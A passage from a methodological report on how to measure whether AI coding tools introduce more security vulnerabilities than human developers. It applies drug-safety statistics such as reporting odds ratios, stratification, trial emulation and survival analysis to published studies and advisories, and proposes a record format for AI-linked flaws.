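In the path traversal example, the share of other flaws hardly changed (95 and 88 per cent), so the PRR and the ROR were almost the same. In general, when an outcome is common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of shares (Cummings, *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*).

The PRR depends on which column one chooses. Flaws that attackers can't reach over a network, for example, are 1.45 times as common among the human-linked cases. Switching columns only inverts the ROR, from 1.56 to 1 ÷ 1.56, but people easily misread it as "56 per cent more likely". It is best to publish the two percentages, along with the PRR for readers who want a single number. The ROR is more useful for further analysis, such as adjusting for language.

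A category this common can't meet the usual PRR threshold. If 80.8 per cent of human-linked flaws are reachable over a network, the PRR can't exceed 100 ÷ 80.8, or 1.24, even if every AI-linked flaw is reachable that way.

Wang and colleagues call the difference significant, but they give the percentages without the number of flaws in each group, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. With 1,000 AI-linked and 6,000 human-linked flaws, the interval for the ROR would be 1.29 to 1.90. With 100 and 600, it would be 0.85 to 2.89, which is compatible with no difference. The labels are also doubtful. Web applications are usually reachable over a network, whoever wrote them, so a detector that tends to mistake modern web code for AI-written code would produce this result by itself.

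The AI-linked flaws had a median severity score of 7.0 out of 10, compared with 7.1 for the human-linked ones, so the figures don't show that AI-linked flaws are more serious overall.

### A fall in one flaw can look like a rise in another

The shares in each row must add up to 100 per cent, so if one type of flaw becomes rarer, the others' shares rise. Suppose people writing a certain amount of code introduce 50 injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program's input, and 50 memory flaws. The table shows three AI tools that write the same amount of code.

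| Tool | Injection flaws | Memory flaws | PRR for injection | ROR for injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids most memory flaws | 50 | 10 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Writes far more injection flaws | 250 | 50 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Doubles both | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The first tool writes the same number of injection flaws as people do and is much safer overall. But injection makes up 83 per cent of its flaws, compared with 50 per cent of people's, so injection looks over-represented. The confidence interval for the ROR is 2.3 to 11, which is above 1, and more data would narrow it without correcting the wrong conclusion. The second tool is three times as dangerous as people but has the same PRR and ROR as the first, and the third is twice as dangerous as people but produces no signal.

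A short formula explains these results. If every type of flaw is equally likely to be found, published and linked to its author within each row, then:

ROR = (AI rate ÷ human rate for this flaw) ÷ (AI rate ÷ human rate for all other flaws)

The amount of code in each row cancels out, so the method works without a count of users or commits. Differences in how often people find flaws or leave signatures on also cancel out. But the ROR can't distinguish a rise in one flaw from a fall in the others. For the first tool, the ROR is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

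The attack-vector figures are ambiguous in the same way. They could mean that AI-written code has 56 per cent more network flaws and the usual number of other flaws, or equally that it has the usual number of network flaws and 36 per cent fewer of the others.

*The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues that the ROR can estimate a true relative risk if researchers treat the database as a case-control study and choose the comparison cases carefully. For code, the comparison would need a type of flaw that the tool makes neither more nor less common. If people and the first tool each wrote 40 flaws of such a type, comparing injection with that type alone would give the correct ratio of 1, from (50 ÷ 40) ÷ (50 ÷ 40). But it is hard to identify such a type without knowing how often people and the tool produce each flaw, and the method is supposed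 to work without those rates.

### Differences in language and application

Memory flaws are common in C, where programmers manage memory by hand, and rare in Python or JavaScript, which manage most memory automatically. Injection flaws are common in web applications. So if developers use AI mainly for web applications, injection will be over-represented in AI-signed commits even if the tools write code exactly as people do.

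Even within AI-written code, the share of files with weaknesses varies greatly by programming language. Schreiber and Tippe's scan found weaknesses in 16 to 19 per cent of the Python files, depending on the AI tool, but in only about 9 per cent of the JavaScript files and 3 to 7 per cent of the TypeScript files.

The usual remedy is to compare like with like in separate groups, or strata, and then combine the results. The following figures are invented.

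| Type of program | AI-signed: injection / other | Not signed: injection / other | PRR | ROR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 60 / 30 | 120 / 80 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| C programs | 1 / 9 | 80 / 720 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 61 / 39 | 200 / 800 | 3.05 | 6.26 |

Taken together, the figures look like strong evidence against the AI tools, with a confidence interval of 4.1 to 9.6 for the ROR. But 90 per cent of the AI-signed flaws are in web applications, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The Mantel-Haenszel formula, a standard way to combine strata, uses the four cells and the total n of each one:

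adjusted ROR = sum of (a × d ÷ n) ÷ sum of (b × c ÷ n)

For web applications, a × d ÷ n is 60 × 80 ÷ 290, or 16.55, and b × c ÷ n is 30 × 120 ÷ 290, or 12.41. For C programs, both values are 0.89. The adjusted ROR is therefore 17.44 ÷ 13.30, or 1.31, with a confidence interval of about 0.8 to 2.2. Nearly all of the apparent effect came from differences in the kind of program.

Wang and colleagues attribute to AI 50.7 per cent of the cases of CWE-1236, an output-escaping flaw, and 43.1 per cent of the cases of CWE-916, a cryptographic flaw. AI's share of all flaws was below 25 per cent, so the ROR would be at least about 3.1 for the first type and 2.3 for the second. These differences are much larger than the one for attack vectors and are worth investigating. But both types could be more common in the languages and applications where the detector finds the most AI code, and the paper does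 not break these results down by language.

Narrow comparisons can also remove a real signal. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart. If researchers compare it only with other cancer drugs, many of which also damage the heart, the signal may disappear. Similarly, comparing Claude Code only with other AI tools would hide any mistake that all of them tend to make. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend starting with the full database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

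### When one project dominates

A single project with hundreds of advisories can hide the over-representation of another type of flaw, which drug safety researchers call masking. Suppose that SQL injection accounts for 20 of 100 AI-signed flaws (20 per cent) and 100 of 1,000 other flaws (10 per cent), giving a PRR of 2. If one project then adds 300 AI-signed flaws, all of them missing permission checks, SQL injection falls to 20 of 400 AI-signed flaws (5 per cent) and the PRR falls to 0.5. The AI tools now seem good at avoiding SQL injection, although their SQL code has not changed.

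Commits with no AI signature can also hide a signal. If the 300 extra flaws are SQL injection and have no AI signature, they go in the second row and raise its SQL injection share from 10 to 31 per cent. The PRR is then 0.65, even if an AI tool wrote all 300. This could realistically happen with OpenClaw, where few of the hundreds of advisories have a confirmed link to an AI tool.

A single project can also create a signal. In the path traversal example, suppose that nine of the 12 AI-signed cases came from one project with no other AI-signed flaws. Without that project, path traversal makes up three of 91 AI-signed flaws, and the PRR drops from 2.4 to about 0.7. The confidence interval doesn't account for this because its calculation assumes the nine cases are independent, even if they all came from one developer's habit.

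Researchers can check for both problems by repeating the calculation with each large project left out in turn. They could also count each type of flaw only once per project, although this would discard information about projects in which a tool kept making the same mistake.

### What a signal is good for

Disproportionality analysis can show that a tool and a type of flaw appear together more often than expected, which helps investigators decide what to examine. It can't give the rate of flaws in AI-written code or show that the tool caused any of them. A lack of signals isn't evidence that a tool is safe, because a tool that doubles every type of flaw leaves their proportions unchanged and produces no signal.

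It is also a poor way to rank tools. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against comparing the safety of medicines in this way, because reporting habits differ and nobody knows how many people took each one. The FDA has nevertheless made good use of one such comparison, between two thyroid medicines that doctors had used interchangeably in children for over 60 years. Its data contained strong signals of severe liver injury for one of them, propylthiouracil, but not for the other. Because similar patients took both medicines, differences between the patients were a less likely explanation. Two coding tools would be comparable if similar developers used them for the same tasks and kept signatures turned on equally often. Even then, the result would apply to one type of flaw and would not show which tool is safer overall.

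Many drug researchers have ignored these limits. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes almost exponential growth in such studies since 2017, helped by free public data and easy online tools. It cites reviews that found over 75 per cent of the studies left out details needed to repeat them, and over 66 per cent over-interpreted their results, for example by claiming causation or calculating risks. Critics have called this habit "pharmacovigilance syndrome".

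In response, 34 experts agreed on a reporting guideline called READUS-PV, published in 2024. Its checklist has 14 items, plus four for the abstract. The items include justifying the choice of comparison group, defining what counts as a case and stating whether anyone reviewed the cases individually. The guideline covers how to report an analysis, not how to do one, so a badly designed study can still satisfy it. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a reply to Fusaroli and colleagues, says the guideline's value in reducing false positives "remains speculative" because nobody has tested it on real analyses.

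Supporters defend the method as a first screening step, where its record is fairly good. The FDA says it was enough on its own to detect fever-related seizures in young children after a flu vaccine, Fluzone, in the 2010–11 season. It also flagged liver damage among users of Hydroxycut, a weight-loss supplement. Investigators then read the patients' records and found that the timing was consistent with the supplement being the cause and that most cases had no other apparent cause. The product was recalled in 2009. A later analysis of old reports about a heart device found that the method would have detected broken wires ten months before the regulator did, although a signal is easier to find when one already knows it is there.

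The screening works best for events that are rare without the drug, and Cutroneo and colleagues recommend other data for common ones such as heart disease. In code, the method would therefore probably be more useful for mistakes that people seldom make than for common ones such as path traversal or SQL injection. Replaying the task could then test whether the tool tends to repeat the mistake.

One search of research preprints found no disproportionality analysis of AI incidents or AI-linked vulnerabilities, but it could easily have missed one. Wang and colleagues compare shares in much the same way but use none of these measures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and lists finding patterns across many incidents among the aims of such analysis. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) borrows from epidemiology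 to separate growing harm from growing use and media attention, as Abraham and colleagues do, but it applies this to changes in the number of incidents, not to whether some kinds are over-represented.

A first analysis of vulnerabilities would need little new data. The Georgia Tech tracker's list supplies the AI-signed row, and most advisories already name a CWE category. Someone would still have to trace the remaining advisories to their introducing commits, using the same method as for the AI-linked ones, and record the language and project of each.

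## Comparing AI-assisted and other development fairly

To learn whether AI tools raise the rate of vulnerabilities, researchers have to compare AI-written code with code that developers wrote without them in similar conditions. Comparable code is hard to find because developers choose when to use AI. Medicine has the same problem. Doctors prescribe heart drugs to people with weak hearts, so people who take them may have more heart attacks than others even if the drugs work. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving the treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome.

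Comparisons can make a coding tool look better or worse than it is when developers use AI for different kinds of work than they do without it. For example, if they use AI mostly for low-risk work, the tool may look safer than it is.

| Type of code | Flaws in AI commits | Flaws in other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Login and payments | 60 in 10,000 | 200 in 50,000 |
| Build scripts and tests | 54 in 90,000 | 20 in 50,000 |
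| Total | 114 in 100,000 | 220 in 100,000 |

AI commits have 50 per cent more flaws than other commits in both types of code, but 48 per cent fewer in total.

In real projects, the mix of tasks depends on whether researchers look at pull requests or direct commits. In the pull-request data that Khosravani and Mockus analysed, 43.0 per cent of agents' pull requests added features, compared with 29.4 per cent of people's. Among direct commits, 55.4 per cent of those by Claude Code mentioned bug fixes, compared with 41.8 per cent of human commits in the same projects. Even for a single agent, Devin, features made up 45 per cent of the labelled pull requests but only 21 per cent of the labelled commits.

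The developers being compared also differ. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where early adopters of AI were submitting nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted it. A simple comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of the tools with the effect of the early adopters' existing work habits.

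### The ideal trial

A randomised trial avoids this bias by assigning the tool by lottery. The trial below would be hard to run, but describing it shows what a study of existing records has to imitate. Epidemiologists call this approach target trial emulation.

| Part | Ideal trial | Imitation with existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 1,000 professional developers in 200 teams, all working on live products and new to AI agents | Developers who met the same conditions on a given date |
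| Tool | One agent with one fixed model, and the usual code review | Developers whose usage logs show that they started using that agent |
| Comparison | Teams that the lottery assigns to work without generative AI | Developers who had not started, matched on language, experience, type of project and earlier flaws |
| Outcome | Vulnerabilities that testers confirm with a working attack, without knowing which group wrote the code | Confirmed vulnerabilities, traced to their commits in the same way for both groups |
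| How long | One year of coding and two more years of looking for flaws | The same periods, counted from the adoption date and from the same date for the matched developers |
| Analysis | By assigned group, even if a team stops using the tool | By status at the start, even if a developer later stops or starts |

The lottery assigns whole teams because colleagues review and reuse each other's code. Analysing people by their assigned group matters because people who give up on a tool are probably not typical of its users.

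Such a trial has to be large because serious flaws are rare. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given increase at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with equal amounts of work in both groups, the comparison group needs about this many flaws:

flaws needed = 7.84 × (1 + 1 ÷ ratio) ÷ (ln ratio)²

Detecting a 50 per cent increase, a ratio of 1.5, requires 80 flaws in the comparison group. If one pull request in 1,000 introduces a vulnerability, each group needs 80,000 pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, active developers each submitted about 21 a month in early 2025, so each group would need around 315 developers for a year. Flaws from the same team tend to resemble each other, which raises the number of developers needed, so 500 per group is a reasonable guess. Detecting a doubling would require only 25 flaws in the comparison group.

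A matched comparison depends on a large assumption, that the matched developers would have had the same flaw rate if none of them had used the tool. Matching can only balance recorded factors, and Git doesn't record how tired a developer was or how sensitive the task seemed.

### Controlled studies with developers

Two studies from 2023 still shape the debate, although they used models long out of date. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's codex-davinci-002 wrote less secure code than those without. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students implement a shopping list in C, some with help from code-cushman-001, another OpenAI model. The students with AI produced security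 bugs at a rate at most 10 per cent higher than those without.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. If a task requires security knowledge that the developer lacks, a bad suggestion can determine whether the code is secure. The main risk in writing a shopping list in C is memory errors, which students make even without AI help. The models and participants also differed, and with so few people the two results could differ partly by chance. The task also seemed to matter in a later study by Asare and colleagues, with 25 participants. Code written with Copilot was more secure on the harder of two problems, but there was no difference on the easier one.

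Jost and colleagues had 159 developers, including freelancers, build part of a web application in Python, with registration, login and a list of links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Two researchers checked each working program for five weaknesses and gave a point for each one it avoided.

| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
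|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs | 47 of 53 | 41 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Mean security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Open to forged requests (CSRF) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

Jost and colleagues report no significant difference in security between the groups, but this doesn't show that the groups were equally secure. The comparison for the paid version came close to significance (p = 0.065 after correction for multiple comparisons) and favoured AI, mainly because fewer participants with Gemini stored passwords insecurely.

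However, the groups may not have been fully comparable. In describing recruitment, Jost and colleagues say participants were "assigned" but don't mention randomization. They also excluded 30 of the original 189 people for using the wrong tools, including 14 of the 67 in the free group. If those 14 left Gemini because it was working poorly on their code, excluding them makes Gemini look better.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional Java developers each do one task with Copilot and another without it. The order of the tasks and which one they did with Copilot were random. One task was to open an encrypted connection. The other was to access a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which lets programs use an account without its password. Copilot greatly helped with the Gmail task, where 20 of 22 developers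 with it produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no program in either group was fully secure.

The study had little chance of finding a difference between the groups for several of the flaws. Nobody in either group checked that the server's name matched its certificate, so the flaw rate was 100 per cent with and without Copilot. The encryption version was outdated or unspecified in 19 of 22 cases without Copilot and 18 of 22 with it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from 17 percentage points in favour of working without Copilot to 26 points in favour of Copilot.

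For the OAuth results, Mousavi and colleagues checked security only in code that worked or nearly worked. Developers who managed this without help were probably more skilled than those who managed it with Copilot, so random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Jost and colleagues also left out programs that didn't work. A trial can avoid this problem by counting every participant and recording "no working program" as a separate outcome.

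### Before-and-after studies of whole projects

Two-hour trials can't show how a project changes over months. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It dated adoption from the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. For percentage changes, the adopters' growth ratio is divided by the comparison group's. If warnings rose by 56 per cent in adopting projects and by 20 per cent in the others, the estimated effect would be 1.56 ÷ 1.20 = 1.30, or a 30 per cent increase.

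In the study, warnings from SonarQube, a code scanner, rose by an estimated 30 per cent, and code complexity rose by 42 per cent. Both increases lasted, but the gain in output faded after two months.

This design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends if nobody had adopted Cursor. He et al. tested this and found no significant differences in the months before adoption. The test can't detect a change that began at the same time as adoption. For example, a team that decides to rewrite its product may adopt Cursor to do it, and the rewrite could produce new warnings whichever editor the team used.

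Developers in the comparison group may also have used AI tools such as Copilot or ChatGPT, which probably affects the comparison. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applied the same design to coding agents. According to *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), it found large gains in output where agents were a project's first AI tool, but minimal gains where the project had used AI editors first.

SonarQube's total combines reliability, maintainability and security warnings, so a project could have 30 per cent more warnings and no new vulnerability. The Cursor study did not count CVEs.

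### Per line, per feature and per project

The 30 per cent increase in warnings is per project. In a second model that held the size of the code base constant, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings (a decrease of about 1 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points), so the extra warnings came mostly with extra code. Complexity still rose by 9 per cent in that model.

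Both results can be right, as in the earlier example of the team that doubled its output with an AI tool. But if the tool made the project grow, the effect per line leaves out part of the tool's influence. A developer who wants to build a particular feature needs a third figure, the effect per feature, which is hard to get from GitHub because nobody records which code belongs to which feature.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, come closest to a fair comparison. They took 787,562 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, and had language models write each function again from its description. Holding the task constant removes confounding by indication. The models' code had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but fewer high-severity memory findings in C.

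The AI versions were also only about half as long. If both versions of a function contain one flaw, the shorter one has about twice as many flaws per line, even though it is no more dangerous. When AI commits are larger, counting flaws per commit can also make AI code look worse, because each commit has more lines that could contain a flaw. In a small sample that Khosravani and Mockus examined, the median commit by the agent OpenHands added 52 lines, and the median human commit added 28.

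Improta and colleagues' comparison may also be unfair to the models. Developers had spent years reviewing and repairing many of the human functions in real projects, while the models wrote theirs from a short description and no developer corrected the result.

### Do bug fixes follow AI commits?

Khosravani and Mockus also looked for signs that AI commits cause later bugs. For each bug fix by a person, they found the previous commit to the same file and checked whether an agent had made it. They divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. Chance alone would produce a ratio of 1. The ratios were 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, another coding agent, so AI commits came before human bug fixes much less often than expected.

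One explanation is that the agents write fewer bugs. Khosravani and Mockus think developers mainly give agents maintenance and repair work, which would make the ratios another case of confounding by indication. But they call the ratios their weakest evidence, because 15 to 46 per cent of later commits were missing from the archive, and the commit they saw before a fix was often not the one that actually preceded it. Bugs in recent AI code may also not have been found yet.

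Agents may also fix their own bugs, and a count of fixes made by people misses those repairs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which the same agent made 69.6 per cent of the fixes to agents' pull requests. Suppose an agent writes 30 per cent of a project's commits and introduces 30 of its 100 bugs. If the agent repairs 21 of its own bugs and people repair the other 79, only nine of those 79, or 11 per cent, come from AI code. Dividing that by the agent's 30 per cent share of commits gives a ratio of 0.38, even though the agent's code is as buggy as everyone else's. Counting fixes by agents as well as people would test this explanation.

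Other studies, however, found more follow-up fixes for AI-involved code. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, the odds that a pull request needed a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) matched AI-involved commits with human ones and found slightly more follow-up fixes for the AI-involved commits over 90 days. All of these studies count ordinary bug fixes, few of which concern security.

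### Comparing developers with themselves

Drug researchers often compare patients with themselves. To learn whether a vaccine causes seizures, they can look at children who had seizures and check whether the seizures were more frequent in the week after the injection than in other weeks. Each child's genes and general health are the same in both periods, so they can't explain a difference.

Researchers could compare the same developer's months with and without an AI tool. Suppose a group of developers introduced 90 vulnerabilities in 60,000 commits during months with the tool, and 40 in 40,000 commits during months without it. The rates are 1.5 and 1.0 per 1,000 commits, a ratio of 1.5. To keep a few prolific developers from dominating the result, researchers should compare each person's two periods first and then combine the comparisons. The same method works for repositories.

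Comparing the same developers before and after they start using AI removes stable differences such as skill and preferred language, but it assumes that nothing else that affects security changes at the same time. Developers gain experience, move to new products and may use AI only for certain tasks. In He and colleagues' company study, which made this comparison for developers' output, the assumption held for light and average users of AI, who had followed the same trend before adoption as colleagues who never used it. It failed for the heaviest users, who presumably produce much of the AI-written code and whose output swung widely before adoption. The estimated rise in output also depended on the method of calculation. It was 42 per cent in the simplest model, 22 per cent when the comparison was with colleagues in the same month, and 14 to 18 per cent, no longer significant, with two newer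 methods.

Code written in one month can also affect the next month's results. Sun and colleagues found that agents tend to copy flaws from nearby code. A flaw that a person wrote in March may therefore reappear in AI-written code in April. Leaving out the first weeks after each switch would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Developers who use AI can also affect the security of their colleagues' code. At the company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. If hurried reviewers miss more flaws in everyone's code, a comparison between AI users and their colleagues won't detect the harm, because it affects both groups. Researchers would have to compare whole companies or separate departments. The company's rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues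 did not count vulnerabilities.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause could not have affected. If people who get a flu vaccine also have fewer car accidents, they are probably more careful in general, and some of the vaccine's apparent benefit may come from their caution.

Flaws in old code could help show how much of a rise in reported flaws comes from people searching harder. An AI tool adopted in 2025 did not write a project's code from 2019, so if more flaws in that code are reported after adoption, the likely reason is extra searching. Suppose that, relative to similar projects without AI, reports of flaws rise by a factor of 2.4 in new code and 1.6 in old code. Dividing 2.4 by 1.6 gives 1.5, which leaves a 50 per cent increase that extra searching does not explain.

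This correction assumes that people put the same extra effort into searching new and old code. It also assumes that new AI-written code doesn't make old lines dangerous, which the upload form in the earlier example did. Researchers could test the first assumption by using several controls, such as old code in different languages or parts of a program that the tool never touched. If the controls produce very different results, the correction is unreliable.

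The company study includes two checks of this kind. The first looked at what authors did after an AI-authored pull request. An increase in fixes alone would suggest faulty code, while an increase in both fixes and features would suggest a busy author. Fixes did not follow AI-authored pull requests more often than features did. The second check estimated the effect of a fictitious model release in August 2025, a month with no real release. The estimated effect on AI users' output was 0.09 on a logarithmic scale, not far from the 0.16 estimated for the real release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither was statistically significant. This similarity is a good reason not to credit Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a jump in output.

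### Following code until flaws surface

Many flaws in recent code have not yet been found, and survival analysis is designed for such incomplete records. Researchers follow each commit from the day it enters the project until someone finds a vulnerability in it, someone removes the code, or the study ends. In the last two cases the commit is "censored", meaning it counts as free of known flaws only for the time researchers could observe it.

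Suppose 1,000 commits enter a study and two turn out to be flawed in the first month. Another 200 then leave because developers rewrite them, and two of the remaining 798 turn out to be flawed in the second month. The Kaplan-Meier method multiplies the shares that remain free of known flaws:

(1 − 2 ÷ 1,000) × (1 − 2 ÷ 798) = 0.9955

So the estimated share with a known flaw after two months is 0.45 per cent, compared with 0.40 per cent from dividing four by 1,000. A related method, Cox regression, compares two groups using a hazard ratio, which is the chance of the event at any given moment in one group relative to the other, among code that has not yet had the event. By contrast, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) checked whether each warning from an AI commit was still present in the project's latest version. A single check like this mixes week-old warnings with others that have had a year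 to disappear.

Survival analysis assumes that code removed during the study (censored code) carries the same risk as code that stays. This assumption could fail if developers rewrite the worst code first. Researchers could test it by searching a sample of the deleted code for flaws. A fair comparison also requires that people find flaws equally quickly in AI-written and other code. If both have the same number of flaws but people find those in AI-written code sooner, the gap in flaws found is widest early on and then shrinks. A gap that lasts for years is better evidence that the number of flaws really differs.

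Rahman and colleagues show how much such results can depend on the method of analysis. They followed 854,139 lines of code from 215 projects and varied how they measured the lines' survival, meaning the time until any later change, not until a vulnerability. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. Only three did when they accounted for lines in the same project often changing together. When they compared code only within the same project, no version showed a difference. A study of vulnerabilities would also need to account for which project each line came from.

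### Outages and waiting lists

Events outside developers' control sometimes affect who can use a tool. If an AI service fails for an afternoon, some developers write by hand the code they would otherwise have given to an agent. Researchers could compare that afternoon's commits with those from the same hours a week earlier. They would have to assume that the outage changed only who wrote the code, not which tasks people did, which is doubtful because developers may postpone the tasks they wanted AI for. Comparing the size and type of commits would reveal some of this. Researchers could also check teams that don't use the service, which should show no change.

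Outages are also too short to affect enough commits. The agents that Khosravani and Mockus tracked made about 320,000 commits in a peak month. Even if a five-hour outage stopped all of them, it would affect only about 2,200 commits. At one vulnerability per 1,000 commits, that is about two vulnerabilities, so reaching the ideal trial's 80 would take around 36 such outages.

Staggered access is more promising. A company with too few licences could draw lots to decide which teams get the tool first, and compare them with the teams still waiting. Some teams will ignore the tool and some on the waiting list will get it elsewhere, but researchers can correct for this:

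effect of use = difference in flaw rate ÷ difference in share of developers using the tool

Suppose a company uses a lottery to decide which teams get licences for an AI tool first. Teams with access have 1.3 flaws per 1,000 commits, and 80 per cent of their developers use the tool. Teams still waiting have 1.0 flaws per 1,000 commits, and 20 per cent of their developers use it. Dividing the difference in flaws (0.3) by the difference in use (0.6) gives an effect of 0.5 extra flaws per 1,000 commits from using the tool. This calculation assumes that access affects security only through use of the tool, which would be false if, for example, the company gave security training along with the licences. Comparing the teams' flaw rates before anyone had access would test whether the lottery produced similar groups. The company that He and colleagues studied had no such lottery, because it did not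 limit licences and developers chose when to start.

### How much of the evidence concerns real vulnerabilities

Very little of this evidence concerns CVEs, and none of it concerns breaches. In the studies by Jost, Mousavi and their colleagues, experts found real weaknesses, but in small programs that nobody was going to release. Most of the larger studies count scanner warnings, later changes or bug fixes.

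Scanner results can also vary greatly with the choice of code. Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *The Quiet Contributions*, scanned projects before and after 4,762 agent pull requests that had drawn no comments, and the number of security warnings stayed the same in 98.5 per cent of cases. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used the same scanner on 675 security-related pull requests, and 15.4 per cent of them added at least one warning. Some of the gap is due to the first study counting net changes, so that a pull request that added one warning and removed another counted as no change. But security work also touches riskier code. Neither scan included human pull requests for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether people would have done better. About 36 per cent of the warnings in the second study concerned slow regular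 expressions, which an attacker might use to stall a program but not to read its data.

Wang and colleagues started from CVEs, but their labels for AI-written code are too unreliable to support a comparison. The Georgia Tech tracker has better labels but no comparison group. Its 78 cases from March would be enough to detect a 50 per cent increase if researchers matched every AI-signed commit with four similar unsigned ones and traced the flaws in both groups the same way. However, that calculation assumes the cases are independent, and more than a quarter come from OpenClaw.

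## What this implies for monitoring AI after release

A monitoring system should preserve the facts that investigators now have to reconstruct, such as which model wrote the flawed lines and why someone attributed the flaw to it. Most of these are easy to record on the day of the commit but hard to recover a year later.

### A record for each case

The table below sets out a possible record, filled in for the path traversal flaw in the OpenClaw plugin.

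| Field | What to enter | Entry for CVE-2026-22171 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of AI authorship | Every trace and its type: session log, signature, bot account, developer's statement, configuration file or detector score | A signature: the co-author line on the whole commit |
| What the AI tool did | Wrote, edited or moved the flawed lines, found the flaw, or wrote the fix | Wrote or moved the lines; nobody has established which |
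| Tool and model version | Tool, version number, model and settings | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5; version and settings unknown |
| Introducing commit | The commit, how someone found it, and any older copy elsewhere | Yifeng Wang's commit of 5 February 2026, traced back from the fix; plugin's own repository unchecked |
| Causality grade | The grade, the reasons and the comparison behind it | "Confirmed", because OpenClaw's earlier code kept the key out of the file path; no comparison stated |
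| Alternative causes | Copied code, the prompt, flawed surrounding code, later edits | The lines may come from the community plugin |
| Assessor | Person, organisation or model, with any stake in the result | GPT-5.4, for Georgia Tech's tracker |
| Revisions | Date, old grade, new grade and reason | None known |

"Confirmed" means only that a language model judged that the AI-signed commit introduced the flaw into OpenClaw, as the other entries show. Without that context, the word sounds as if Claude made the mistake.

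Each field needs an "unknown" option, so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for evidence that the tool wasn't involved. Old grades should also stay visible, with the date and reason for each change. For example, the grade should fall if somebody finds the two lines in an older version of the plugin. Without this history, a researcher who downloads the list twice can't tell whether the cases changed or only the verifier did.

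A CVE record has room for very little of this information. It lists the affected versions, the type of weakness and references, and often a severity score and credits. The credits can name a tool that helped find the flaw, but they have no category for a tool that wrote it. The record also has no separate field for the commit that introduced the flaw, although a project can give the affected versions as a range of commits, as the Linux kernel's developers do. If more projects did this, trackers could skip tracing a fix back to the introducing commit, which is where SZZ makes most of its mistakes.

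Records of AI incidents, by contrast, identify an AI system but have no place for a commit, because they were designed for AI in general. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* compares several of them, including a proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Record | How it identifies the AI system | Information about cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged developer and deployer | Optional labels, which one scheme marks as "known" or "potential" |
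| European Commission's template | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | What went wrong and the likely cause; the root cause can wait for the final report |
| OECD framework | Context of use, autonomy, other systems involved | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as misuse and human error |
| CSET proposal | Technical documents about the model and its data | Detailed categories from the start |

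The "known" and "potential" labels come closest to grading causality, but nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's labelling schemes to all of its cases. The Commission's staged approach suits vulnerabilities better than CSET's, because maintainers seldom know the cause of a vulnerability when they publish an advisory.

### Vendors hold the missing denominator

Even with perfect records, no one could calculate a rate without knowing how much code each tool wrote. Only the vendors come close to knowing this, because the public sees only the commits that carry a tool's signature. Most tools send each request to the vendor's servers, where the vendor can count the lines each model version produced. An editor can also report which suggestions the user accepted.

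A total from the vendor's servers would still be the wrong denominator if the flaws came only from public projects, because it includes unpublished code. Suppose two tools each write 500 million lines a month, and users publish 20 per cent of the first tool's code and 2 per cent of the second's. If both tools have one known vulnerability per million published lines, the first has 100 and the second has 10. Dividing by all the lines written would then give the first tool a rate ten times higher.

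| | First tool | Second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written | 500 million | 500 million |
| Lines published | 100 million | 10 million |
| Known vulnerabilities | 100 | 10 |
| Per million lines written | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Per million lines published | 1 | 1 |

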